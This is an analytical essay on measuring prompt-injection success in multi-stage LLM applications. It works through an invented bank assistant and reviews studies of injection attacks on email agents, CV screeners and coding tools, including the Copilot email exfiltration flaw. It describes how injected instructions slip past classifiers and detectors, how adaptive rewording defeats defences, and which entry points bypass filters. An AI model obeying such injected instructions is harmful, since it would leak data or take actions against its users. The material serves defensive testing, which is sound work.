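In the bank's assistant, the fault is the core model's tendency to follow a certain payload. A test reveals this fault only if the payload reaches the core model with its instruction intact and the model follows it. The effect must then get past the back-end service and the output filter, and the tester must look where it appears. A payload that stops at the intent classifier never reaches the core model, so it cannot reveal a weakness there, just as a test cannot reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs.

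According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt added the last condition later than the others because an automated test must also detect the failure. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that most of a program's final state could be wrong while the test checks only the parts that are right. A tester who reads only the chat window can miss a successful attack in the same way. If the core model opens a forbidden dispute and then writes an ordinary reply, the attack has succeeded, but the evidence is in the bank's dispute records.

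In ordinary software too, errors often disappear before they reach the output. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) lists earlier studies that put the rate between 7.4% and 78%. The studies used different programming languages, kinds of fault and definitions, so no single figure applies to LLM applications. They suggest that a correct-looking output is weak evidence that every earlier step worked correctly.

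A core model is only partly like a faulty program. Nobody can fix a model's weakness by editing a line of code, because no known line causes it. A model's output is also usually partly random, so the same payload may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Even a test that meets all four conditions therefore samples only one of the model's possible responses.

In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) define testability as the probability that a test exposes a problem if the program has a fault. This probability depends on the choice of inputs and on the oracle, the person or program that judges each result. They warn developers against raising testability by making a program fail more easily, because it will then also fail more easily in use. A safer way is to observe more of what happens inside the program. For the bank, removing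 the intent classifier from the live product would expose the core model's weaknesses to criminals as well as testers. Logging what the core model receives and produces helps only the testers, as long as the bank protects the logs.

### The bank's thousand payloads

The reachability model leads directly to a calculation. Let $r$ be the reach rate, the share of submitted payloads that arrive at the core model with their instruction intact. Let $c$ be the conditional success rate, the share of those that the core model follows. The core model then follows a share

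$$f = r \times c$$

of all submitted payloads. If a share $d$ of the payloads it follows also get past the downstream stages, the end-to-end attack success rate is

$$e = r \times c \times d$$

These formulas don't require the stages to be independent, because each share counts only the payloads that passed the earlier stages.

Suppose the tester sends the bank's assistant 1,000 payloads, and the bank's logs show where each one ended.

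| Stage | Stopped or neutralised | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | 900 | 100 |
| Query rewriter | 60 | 40 |
| Core model | 32 | 8 |
| Back-end authorisation | 6 | 2 |
| Output filter | 0 | 2 |

The reach rate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The core model follows 8 of those 40, so the conditional success rate is 20% and $f$ is 0.8%. Two of the 8 get past the downstream stages, which makes $d$ 25% and the end-to-end rate 0.2%.

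Of all the attacks, 99.8% failed, but the core model followed one in five of those it received. A report could truthfully cite either figure. The core model refused or ignored only 32 of the 998 failed attacks. The other 966 failed at other stages, including six that the core model had followed.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates some underlying quantity, and that testers should define this quantity before they compare rates. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would mean little, however many patients took part. Similarly, the bank's 0.2% is an estimate for the whole stack, so comparing it with another company's 20% for a bare model would not show which model is safer.

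Each rate also has some sampling error. The usual textbook interval for a proportion works poorly with so few successes, and for 2 out of 1,000 it even extends below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ payloads, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The end-to-end rate of 0.2% has an interval from about 0.055% to 0.73%. For the conditional rate of 20%, the interval runs from about 10% to 35%. It is much wider because it rests on 40 payloads rather than 1,000.

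The estimate of $d$ is based on only 8 payloads, and its interval runs from about 7% to 59%. The individual cases matter more here than the statistics. The back-end service follows written rules, so the bank can look up why it allowed the two successful attacks and should expect it to allow similar ones until someone changes the rules.

### Conditional and direct success

The conditional success rate covers only payloads that got through the filters. A company that plans to replace its intent classifier, or to use the same core model in another product, needs the direct success rate, which is the share of payloads the core model follows when the tester sends it the whole set and bypasses the upstream stages. The two rates can differ because the filters remove payloads by topic and wording rather than at random.

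The payloads that pass a filter may succeed against the core model more or less often than the full set would. Those that pass the bank's intent classifier may work unusually well, because requests about cards and transfers fit the core model's tools and instructions. But a filter may also remove the bluntest commands and leave payloads so indirect that the core model doesn't recognize what they ask for. At least one measurement of real filters supports the second possibility. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, attacks that the detectors flagged triggered the forbidden tool more often than attacks the detectors missed.

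Let $s$ be the share of the stopped payloads that the core model would have followed. If the query rewriter doesn't change how well the surviving payloads work, the direct success rate is

$$D = r\,c + (1-r)\,s$$

The bank learns $r$ and $c$ from the filtered test, but nothing about $s$. $D$ is 0.8% if the core model would have followed none of the 960 stopped payloads, and 96.8% if it would have followed all of them. Even perfect logs of the filtered test would not narrow this range.

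Suppose the tester then delivers all 1,000 payloads directly, and the core model follows 350 of them. The direct success rate is 35%, compared with a conditional rate of 20%. The core model follows about 36% of the payloads that the filters had stopped, so in this case the filters removed somewhat stronger payloads than they let through.

The formula is less exact if the rewriter weakens or strengthens the payloads that pass the classifier. Direct delivery would then differ from the filtered test both in which payloads reach the core model and in their wording.

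### What zero successes show

Many security reports contain a zero. Suppose that the core model had followed none of the 40 payloads it received. That would not show that its true rate is zero, since a model that follows 2% of such payloads would produce the same result about 45% of the time. The usual upper limit is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have only a 5% probability:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

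If every attack fails, the upper bound on the success rate is about 7% for 40 payloads and about 0.3% for 1,000. When a tester sends 1,000 payloads and only 40 reach the core model, the bound for the core model is therefore about 7%. The 0.3% bound applies to the complete stack, and only for attacks like those in the test, sent through the filters as they were that day. A tester who sees only the chat window sees 1,000 failed attacks and may wrongly report 0.3% as the bound for the core model.

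The formula also assumes that each payload succeeds or fails independently. Testers often make many variants of one idea, and if the intent classifier or the core model rejects one variant, it will probably reject most of the others. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a recent claim by Anthropic, which commissioned Trajectory Labs to test models inside coding tools with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in a setting called auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If every attempt in a scenario had the same outcome, the effective sample would be 72 and the limit about 4%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between. The test also covered the models only inside the product, so it does not show how often they would follow the injections elsewhere.

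These statistics account only for chance. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Testing more payloads would narrow the interval around the bank's end-to-end rate, but that rate would still not measure the core model.

A 95% limit also doesn't mean that the core model has a 95% chance of being safe. Bertolino and Strigini illustrate the difference with a hypothetical 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect. The perfect programs all pass a series of tests, and each faulty one has a 5% chance of passing, so about 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass too. A program that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being perfect, although a tester could claim "95% confidence" in it. That chance depends on how many programs were perfect to begin with, which the 95% figure doesn't take into account.

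### How far ten failures should change a belief

Bayes' rule combines the test results with what the tester believed beforehand. Let $v$ be the tester's initial probability that the core model is vulnerable, and let $a$ be the probability that a single payload would expose a vulnerable model. A sound model follows no payloads at all. After $T$ failures in a row, the probability that the model is vulnerable is

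$$P(\text{vulnerable}\mid T\text{ failures}) = \frac{v\,(1-a)^T}{v\,(1-a)^T + (1-v)}$$

Bertolino and Strigini derive an equivalent formula for the probability that a program has no faults.

Suppose the tester initially puts the chance that the core model is vulnerable at 50%. As in the bank example, a vulnerable model follows 35% of payloads delivered directly and 20% of those that pass the filters. With a reach rate of 4%, the chance that it receives and follows a given payload is $0.04 \times 0.20$, or 0.8%. Ten attacks would therefore all fail against a vulnerable model with a probability of $0.992^{10}$, or about 92%, and would certainly all fail against a sound one. Because these probabilities are close, ten failures lower the tester's estimate only from 50% to 48%.

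When payloads go directly to the core model, a vulnerable model would resist all ten with a probability of $0.65^{10}$, or 1.3%. Ten failures would therefore lower the tester's belief that the model is vulnerable from 50% to about 1%.

The table adds a tester who can detect only completed attacks, which get past the bank's downstream stages a quarter of the time.

| Test | Chance that one payload exposes a vulnerable model | Belief after ten failures | Failures equal to ten direct ones |
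|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on, only completed attacks visible | 0.2% | 49.5% | about 2,150 |
| Filters on, core model's output visible | 0.8% | 48% | about 540 |
| Direct delivery, core model's output visible | 35% | 1.3% | 10 |

A tester's initial confidence that the core model is vulnerable matters less than whether the attacks pass through the filters or go directly to the model. A tester who starts at 90% would still be at 89% after ten failed attacks through the filters, but would drop to 11% after ten failed attacks sent directly.

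Sending more payloads, as the table might suggest, makes up for the filters only if the reach rate is really 4%. A tester who can't see the logs doesn't know the rate, and the classifier may have stopped the whole batch. If the tester thinks a reach rate of zero is just as likely as one of 4%, even a thousand failures would lower the probability that the core model is vulnerable only from 50% to about 33%. Further failures would hardly change it, because the results look the same from the outside whether the core model is sound or never received an attack.

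The example overstates what direct testing can show, because it considers only two kinds of core model, sound and vulnerable. A model that follows 2% of directly delivered payloads falls between the two. If the tester were choosing between that model and a sound one, ten failed direct attacks would lower their belief that the model is vulnerable only from 50% to 45%. Ten direct tests can rule out a very weak core model, but a bank that handles thousands of messages a day also has to worry about a 2% rate.

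### Multiplying the miss rates of several filters

A team that knows how often each of its filters misses an attack may be tempted to multiply the rates. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%, the product is 2%. This is correct only if the filters make their mistakes independently. The general rule is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

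The last term is the miss rate of filter $B$ on the attacks that filter $A$ missed. If the same attacks are hard for both filters to catch, this rate will be higher than $B$'s miss rate on the full set of attacks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues' results show how large the error can be. After the contest, they ran several detectors on 25,323 attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. One detector reads only the text, while TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text. They ran TaskTracker with different models. The joint miss rates below come from their results for combinations of detectors.

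| Detectors | Product of the separate miss rates | Attacks that all of them missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 and with Phi-4 | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| All three | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All three and an LLM judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The text classifier and TaskTracker work in different ways, and their joint miss rate is fairly close to the product of their separate miss rates. The two versions of TaskTracker, however, miss many of the same attacks. The Phi-4 version missed 11.9% of all the attacks, but about 31% of those that the Phi-3 version had missed. For all four detectors together, multiplying the four miss rates gives about two attacks getting through, while the measured rate corresponds to about fifty.

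The contestants knew which defences they faced, and some levels required them to get past every detector at once. This may have produced more shared misses than ordinary attacks would. One filter can also catch what another misses, in which case multiplying their individual miss rates would overstate the joint miss rate. Noumi and colleagues make a similar point about graders, recommending that a second grader use a different provider's model or a different kind of evidence because two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

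The bank's figures avoid this problem because the logs record each payload's path through the whole stack. The query rewriter neutralised 60 of the 100 payloads that the intent classifier had let through, so the rewriter's 40% miss rate was measured only on those 100. If the team had tested the rewriter separately on all 1,000 payloads, it might have found a miss rate of 20%. Multiplying that by the classifier's 10% would have given a reach rate of 2%, half the true rate of 4%.

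## Experiments that record what happens at each stage

The bank's thousand payloads are invented, but a few published experiments similarly follow attack texts through several stages. The largest is LLMail-Inject, the email contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues organised. Its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 unique prompts. Smaller studies switch filters on and off and compare how many attacks succeed. Some of these studies replace the core model with hand-written rules, which produce some of their most striking results.

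### The email contest

Each participant in LLMail-Inject played an attacker who could email a user who had an LLM assistant. To win, the participant had to make the assistant send an email that the user hadn't asked for, with the required content and to the required address. The email program was simulated, but the core models were real.

Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) describes 40 levels, each with its own combination of retrieval set-up, core model and defence. The core model was either GPT-4o mini or Phi-3-medium. The five defence settings were spotlighting, a text classifier, TaskTracker, an LLM judge, and a combination of defences. The LLM judge is a second language model that checks whether the incoming text contains an attack.

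The contest recorded each objective separately. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), a later analysis of the public data, turns these records into six labels:

1. The assistant retrieved the attacker's email.
2. The email got past the defence.
3. The assistant called its tool for sending email.
4. The outgoing email had the right destination.
5. The outgoing email had the right content.
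6. The attack was a full success.

The labels show partial successes. If the assistant called the tool but got the address wrong, the core model still obeyed the attacker. A test that checks only for full success would count that attack as a failure.

Only 0.814% of submissions in the contest's first phase and 0.337% in the second fully succeeded. A classifier that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure on this data.

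The low success rate also affects detector tests that reuse the submissions. *CourtGuard* (2025), which presents a detector made of several LLM agents, draws a random sample of 5,000 submissions and treats all of them as attacks. At the contest's success rates, the sample would contain only about 17 to 41 successful attacks. The detector's recall, the share of attacks it catches, would therefore mostly measure how well it recognises attempts that failed anyway. The organisers also say that some submissions were never meant as attacks, so a detector that correctly lets a harmless message through could be counted as missing an attack.

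### What the detectors removed

About 29,000 of the unique prompts made the assistant call the tool, but only about 3,000 of these also evaded the defences. The remaining 26,000 are the most valuable part of the contest data because they show what the core model did with emails that a defence had caught, which the logs of a live product with a blocking detector do not show.

| | Core model calls the tool | Core model does not call the tool |
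|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the email | The detector was needed | The attack would have failed anyway |
| Detector misses the email | The attack gets through | The core model did not follow the attack |

By comparing the two rows, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that flagged attacks triggered the tool much more often than missed ones.

By Bayes' rule, this also tells us something about the detectors:

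$$\frac{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{tool called})}{P(\text{flagged})}=\frac{P(\text{tool called}\mid\text{flagged})}{P(\text{tool called})}$$

If flagged attacks trigger the tool more often than attacks do overall, the right-hand side is greater than one. The left-hand side must be too, so the detector catches a larger share of the attacks that work than of all attacks.

Suppose a detector flags 500 of 1,000 attacks, and the core model would follow 150 of the flagged attacks and 50 of the others. The detector's recall on the full set is 50%, which understates its value because it catches 75% of the 200 attacks that would work. The conditional success rate is 10% (50 of the 500 unflagged attacks), half the direct success rate of 20% (200 of all 1,000).

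The contest doesn't show why the detectors caught more of the attacks that work. The bluntness of some commands may be one reason. Another may be that participants who reworded an attack to get past a detector also made it harder for the core model to understand.

Differences between levels could also contribute. If the levels where the core model is easiest to fool use a detector that raises many alarms, the pooled data will show a link between alarms and tool calls even if no single level does. A team that repeats the comparison on its own stack should therefore compare flagged and unflagged payloads for the same core model and retrieval set-up.

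The result may not apply to an intent classifier, which sorts by topic and might let the stronger payloads through.

### Why 3,000 out of 29,000 is not a miss rate

The 3,000 and 29,000 figures are counts of unique prompts from a contest in which people chose what to send, where to send it and when to stop. Their ratio, about 10%, therefore doesn't measure the share of working attacks that the defences miss.

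The share of tool calls that evade the judge depends partly on how long participants keep trying. Suppose a participant writes ten versions of an attack that all trigger the tool, and the judge catches every one. The eleventh version gets through, and the participant moves on to another level. That makes one evasion in eleven tool calls, or 9%. If the participant had given up after the tenth version, the rate would have been 0% with the same judge and core model.

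The pooled miss rate also depends on how participants divide their attacks among the defenses. If one detector misses 35% of working attacks and another misses 1%, the pooled rate is 18% when each receives half of the attacks, but 9.5% when the stronger one receives three quarters of them. Spotlighting complicates the count further because it marks outside text rather than flagging attacks, so getting past it isn't the same kind of event as getting past a detector.

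Each unique prompt was submitted 2.2 times on average, and a participant could try the same text at several levels. A prompt might get past one defence but not another, and GPT-4o mini might follow it when Phi-3 does not.

Running every detector on the same attacks gives a much better estimate. Of the 25,323 attacks that had triggered the tool, text classifiers caught 60–68%, missing roughly 8,100 to 10,100 each, while the LLM judge caught 99.4%, missing about 150.

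The judge's misses were also unusually hard for the other detectors to catch. About fifty of them, or a third, got past the text classifier and both versions of TaskTracker, compared with only 4.4% of the whole set. Adding those three detectors to the judge therefore helps, but much less than their results on the whole set suggest.

These figures don't measure false positives, since the set contains only attacks. A judge that called every email an attack would catch 100% of them. The judge also adds a language model call for each text it reads, which could be a serious burden for a busy mailbox.

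### Replays on other models

Replays of a subset of the contest prompts succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. In the contest, about 14% of unique prompts triggered the tool. The higher replay rates probably reflect the choice of prompts more than any special weakness in these models, because a set that favours proven attacks will have a high success rate against almost any similar model.

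For the same reason, the 58% is not an estimate of how often the full set of participants' prompts would succeed if sent directly to GPT-4o. The replays are more useful for comparing the models. Training against injection seems to help, but SecAlign still followed about a third of these prompts.

### Switching stages off

The contest compares defences across many attackers. An ablation instead keeps the attacks fixed and removes stages from the stack, so any change in the success rate comes from removing those stages. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) does this for software that screens job applicants. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the screener should score the CV without obeying it.

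The defence has four stages. One removes text that a human reader wouldn't see, another converts unusual characters to ordinary ones, and a third redacts phrases that resemble instructions. The last, the fence, puts the rest of the CV in a marked block, which the developer's prompt labels as data.

Barach generated 104 CVs and put payloads in 72 of them. An attack succeeds if the screener follows its instructions, if the CV's score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the CV moves up to the best verdict. Scores and verdicts are always compared with those for the same CV without the payload, so a strong candidate's high score doesn't count as a successful attack.

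| Stages switched on | Successful attacks out of 72 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| Redaction of instructions | 44 | 61.1% |
| Removal of unseen text | 24 | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 12 | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0 | 0% |
| All three filters and the fence | 0 | 0% |

The filters reduce the number of successful attacks from 72 to 12, and the fence alone reduces it to zero. But the screener in this test is a program with a fixed rule, not a language model. It follows instructions outside the fence and ignores instructions inside it, so no attack can work once the CV is inside the fence. Barach acknowledges this and says the success rate against a real hosted model would be above zero.

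He still thinks the order of the results would carry over, with separation of instructions and data ahead of filtering. That depends on how often a real model obeys text inside the fence. Call this share $q$. Then the fence alone leaves a success rate of $q$, the three filters alone leave 16.7%, and all four stages together leave

$$0.167 \times q$$

provided that the payloads the filters miss are neither easier nor harder to follow than the rest. If $q$ is 5%, the fence alone is much better than the filters. If $q$ is 30%, the filters alone are better, and the complete stack still gets the rate down to 5%. A real model would also ignore some instructions outside the fence, which would make the filters look better still.

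Nobody can determine $q$ from the simulation. Barach describes his rule as an idealised version of what training like SecAlign's achieves, so it is a rough warning that SecAlign followed 32% of the replayed email prompts. Those prompts were probably much harder to resist than Barach's, so the fence might do better on his CVs. Even so, the 32% result is a good reason to keep the filters.

The ablation is also incomplete. The four stages can each be on or off, and the table covers six of the sixteen possible combinations. The stage that converts unusual characters never runs alone, so the results don't show how much it contributes.

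Another result depends less on the screener's rule. Separately from the four stages, a detector scans each CV and can send it to a person for review. It flagged 68 of the 72 payloads (94.4%), yet 12 payloads got through the three filters and changed the outcome, so at least eight of those 12 had been flagged. Reporting the detection rate as the share of attacks stopped would therefore be wrong unless the application held back the flagged CVs. The detector raised no false alarms on the 32 clean CVs, but with so few, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%.

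### Pass rates reported as attack success

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) tests 250 payloads, 25 in each of ten categories, against an assistant that is supposed to answer only questions about email. It reports an "attack success rate" for each category under four settings: no defence, a keyword filter, a filter that also looks for odd structure, and a filter that also checks the intent of the message.

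| Setting | Payloads that pass, out of 250 | Overall rate | Range across the ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 250 | 100% | 100% |
| Keywords | 140 | 56% | 24–84% |
| Keywords and structure | 107 | 43% | 24–72% |
| Keywords, structure and intent | 91 | 36% | 12–76% |

This study counts an attack as successful if it gets past the filter, so the 100% in the top row, where there is no filter, is true by definition. These figures are close to reach rates, in the terms used for the bank. They would be attack success rates only if the core model followed every payload it received.

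The assistant behind the filters is a rule-based simulation, but the paper also discusses how well models resist the attacks. It gives success rates of 76%, 24% and 12% for three categories against the most advanced models. These are the same as the categories' success rates against the strictest filter. The figures measure the filter, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's claim about language models.

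A smaller oddity in the results table is that the pass rate in one category rises from 72% to 76%, a difference of one payload out of 25, when the intent check is added. According to Wang, each stricter setting adds checks to the one before it, so a payload that the weaker filter blocks should stay blocked. Wang attributes the rise to a blind spot in the intent check, but that could explain only why the new check catches nothing, not why an extra payload passes. Either the strictest filter dropped one of the earlier checks or there is an error somewhere. The extra payload hardly affects the overall rate.

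The study's highest figure, 97.6% for a combination of two kinds of attack, comes from a formula:

$$P_A + P_B - P_A P_B + \epsilon$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the pass rates of the two kinds, and $\epsilon$ is a bonus between 0.04 and 0.14 that Wang adds when the two kinds seem to complement each other. Here $P_A$ is 76% and $P_B$ is 44%, which gives 86.6% before the bonus.

Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent attempts passes. But a combined payload is a single text that may contain the warning signs of both kinds of attack. If the filter reacts to either sign, and the two are independent, the chance of passing is $P_A P_B$, or about 33%. Combining attacks could therefore make them easier to catch, but only a test with real combined payloads would show whether it does.

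The intent check in the strictest setting flags tasks unrelated to email, which makes it the closest thing in these experiments to an upstream intent classifier. The number of payloads that pass falls from 107 to 91 under this setting. But the setting also adds checks for manipulative language, fictional framing and instructions wrapped in other formats, so the intent check may account for only some of that drop.

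### No successes in 200 attacks

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, used real models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. They report 400 evaluations of 55 attacks, half of them with the defence switched off. In the 200 evaluations with a defence on, they report an attack success rate of 0% for every defence.

The study covers three defences in different positions. A coordinator classifies the user's message before the core model and refuses anything that looks like an attack. In a separate chain, a guard checks the core model's answer before the user sees it. The third and simplest defence is a filter that looks for fixed patterns. The upper limits in the table come from the same 95% calculation applied to the bank's zero results and assume that every run is independent.

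| Defence | Successes with it off | Successes with it on | Upper limit with it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 | about 3% |
| Coordinator | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | about 6% |
| Guard on the answer | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 | about 6% |

Without the guard, 30% of the attacks in that set-up worked. The guard acts only after the core model has answered, so the model presumably still obeyed about as many attacks, and the guard removed the results. The zero recorded with the guard is therefore not evidence that the core model resists attacks. In the paper's complete architecture, a guard also checks the answers to messages that the coordinator lets through, and the results don't show whether the coordinator or the guard stopped a given attack.

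Zero successful attacks doesn't show that the coordinator caught them all either. Suppose it misses one attack in ten, and the core model follows 20% of those, as it did without a defence. Then 2% of attacks would succeed end to end, and 50 in a row would all fail about 36% of the time.

Repeated attacks weaken the evidence further. Hossain and colleagues list 15 different attacks for the coordinator and 15 for the guard, so the 50 runs in each set-up must include repeats. If an attack always has the same outcome against the same defence, each zero is based on only 15 distinct cases, and the upper limit rises from about 6% to 18%.

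The pattern filter has the weakest test of all, because Hossain and colleagues tested it on the dataset its patterns came from. Its result of zero shows that the patterns match those attacks. Barach argues that a test containing only the phrasings a detector was built for measures nothing beyond its own construction. In his own study, half of the payloads use wording chosen to avoid his detector's patterns.

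Hossain and colleagues also conclude that their defences preserved full functionality for harmless queries, but their results contain no counts for such queries. A coordinator that refused every message would have had the same 0% attack success rate. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that, with these two models, each defence stopped the tested attacks that succeeded without it. Hossain and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defences for future work.

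### How far the results apply to live products

None of these experiments used a commercial application with all its stages in place. The email contest comes closest, with real models, real attackers and a separate record for each objective, but it has no query rewriter and no back-end service that checks whether the user may take an action. None of the studies measures the effect of an intent classifier separately. The bank's classifier stopped 900 of 1,000 payloads, but there is still no good published estimate of how many attacks such classifiers stop, or which ones.

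The core models are also old. Llama2-13B dates from 2023, and GPT-4o mini and Phi-3 were already available when the contest opened in 2024. Newer models may resist the same attacks better, as GPT-5 mini did compared with GPT-4o, but newer agents can also do more damage when an attack works. The success rates will therefore become outdated sooner than the finding that a detector can remove the attacks a model would have been most likely to follow.

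Data from live products mostly shows how many attacks arrive. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs from a commercial screening company, in which around 1% (roughly 2,000) contained hidden injections. That figure doesn't show how many of these injections changed a hiring decision or which stage stopped the others.

One clue about the stages comes from the same study's finding that false qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many screening systems first extract fields such as skills and years of experience, then score only those. An instruction may be lost during extraction, while an invented job passes through as ordinary data. A tester who submitted only instructions could see every attack fail and still miss the easiest way to manipulate the system. Barach's fence wouldn't stop an invented job either, because the screener is supposed to read that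 part of the CV.

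## How a payload that is blocked today can reach the core model later

An end-to-end test reflects the filters as they were on the day of the test. In the bank's example, 960 of the 1,000 payloads never reached the core model intact, and the direct test showed that the model would have followed about 340 of them. Only the intent classifier and the query rewriter stopped those attacks. They could succeed later, with no change to the core model, if an attacker rewords them or finds another route to the model, or if the bank changes its filters.

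### New wording

Testers often start with public lists of payloads. Developers train injection detectors on the same lists, so a detector may catch those payloads more reliably than ones a real attacker writes.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much better attack classifiers perform on datasets they were trained on than on new ones. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, collected about 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. He trained simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity instead of the text itself. He first tested them in the usual way, on unseen examples from the datasets used in training. Then he left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out.

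He reports the results as AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With activity from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test on familiar datasets to 0.912 in the stricter test on new ones. The detector therefore misranked about 88 in 1,000 pairs of attacks and harmless prompts in the stricter test, up from about 4. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on one collection of attacks against a password-guarding assistant, but by only about one percentage point on another dataset.

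One possible reason is that many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can get the right answer by recognising where a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier that identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But removing the suspicious features he identified hardly changed the results, so he doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

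An unfamiliar dataset is still a fairly mild test, because its attacks were not written to beat this particular detector. An adaptive attacker sees an attempt fail, changes it and tries again. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran both fixed and adaptive attacks against the same two defences. Their own defence, the Sanitizer, is a language model that rewrites each tool result before the agent reads it, removing instructions unrelated to the user's task. It works much like the bank's query rewriter, but its purpose is security. On the standard attacks in AgentDojo, the agent benchmark that Liu also used, the Sanitizer cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to 0%. The other defence, PromptArmor, uses a language model to find and remove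 injections. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo.

The staged test used AgentDojo's tasks in a simulated Slack workplace. The researchers first tried the benchmark's existing attacks. Where these failed, they tried seven new templates that look less like typical injections. If those failed too, a language model that knew about the defence rewrote the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from earlier attempts.

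| Defence | Existing attacks | New templates | Adaptive attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Each stage's figure is the percentage of all cases in which an attack newly succeeded at that stage, so the figures add up to the total. A tester who stopped after the first stage would have reported a 0% attack success rate for the Sanitizer, but a more persistent attacker would have succeeded in 30% of cases.

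PromptArmor's 3.5% in the adaptive stage is low partly because only 28% of the cases were left by then. The adaptive attacks succeeded in an eighth of those, compared with a fifth of the 87.5% left for the Sanitizer. The cases left for PromptArmor were probably the hardest, including some in which the agent would have ignored the attack anyway.

The comparison between the two defences isn't neutral, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues built one of them and wrote the new templates. The rise from 0% to 30% is more convincing, since it counts against their own defence. But it comes from a single group of tasks, and other applications could give quite different results.

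Two measurements would have given warning before the adaptive attacks. The first is the direct success rate. In a separate run without any defence, GPT-4o followed about 60% of the first-stage attacks on the Slack tasks, so the agent's own resistance contributed little to the 0% success rate with the Sanitizer. The second is the share of attacks a filter catches when they come from a source not used to develop it. An adaptive test also shows how the success rate grows with the attacker's effort, so its result should include the number of attempts allowed.

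Fixed benchmarks can also exaggerate the danger. Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had selected and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

### Another entrance

The bank's intent classifier checks only what customers type into the chat window. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, documents, emails and calendar invitations among the other ways a payload can reach a model. Attackers can also plant instructions in an assistant's long-term memory or in the documents it searches, where they may remain after the conversation ends. One planted document can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

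At the bank, the shop names in the transaction list already bypass both upstream stages. Suppose the bank later adds an internal API for its call-centre software. The developers may connect that software directly to the core model because staff have already sorted the requests by purpose, which is sensible if the classifier exists only to sort requests. But a customer's complaint pasted in by an employee would then reach the core model without passing the stage that stopped 900 of the tester's 1,000 payloads.

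One real case is CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email as background material, follow the instructions and disclose internal data to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. The researchers who found the flaw reported that the email also got past a classifier meant to catch such injections. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. A tester who only typed payloads into Copilot's chat window would not have tested this path.

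The same detector can protect some inputs much better than others. In Fomin's comparison, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attempt to extract hidden information but only 37.3% of indirect injections. A good result on chat messages is therefore weak evidence of how well the same detector works on documents.

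An average over all entrances can hide the problem. If a tester sends a share $w_i$ of the payloads through entrance $i$, which has a reach rate of $r_i$, the overall reach rate is

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose the tester sends 990 payloads through the bank's chat window, where 4% reach the core model, and ten through shop names, where 90% do. The overall reach rate is 4.9%, which looks almost as good as before. But an attacker who controls a shop's name would send payloads through it, where 90% reach the core model.

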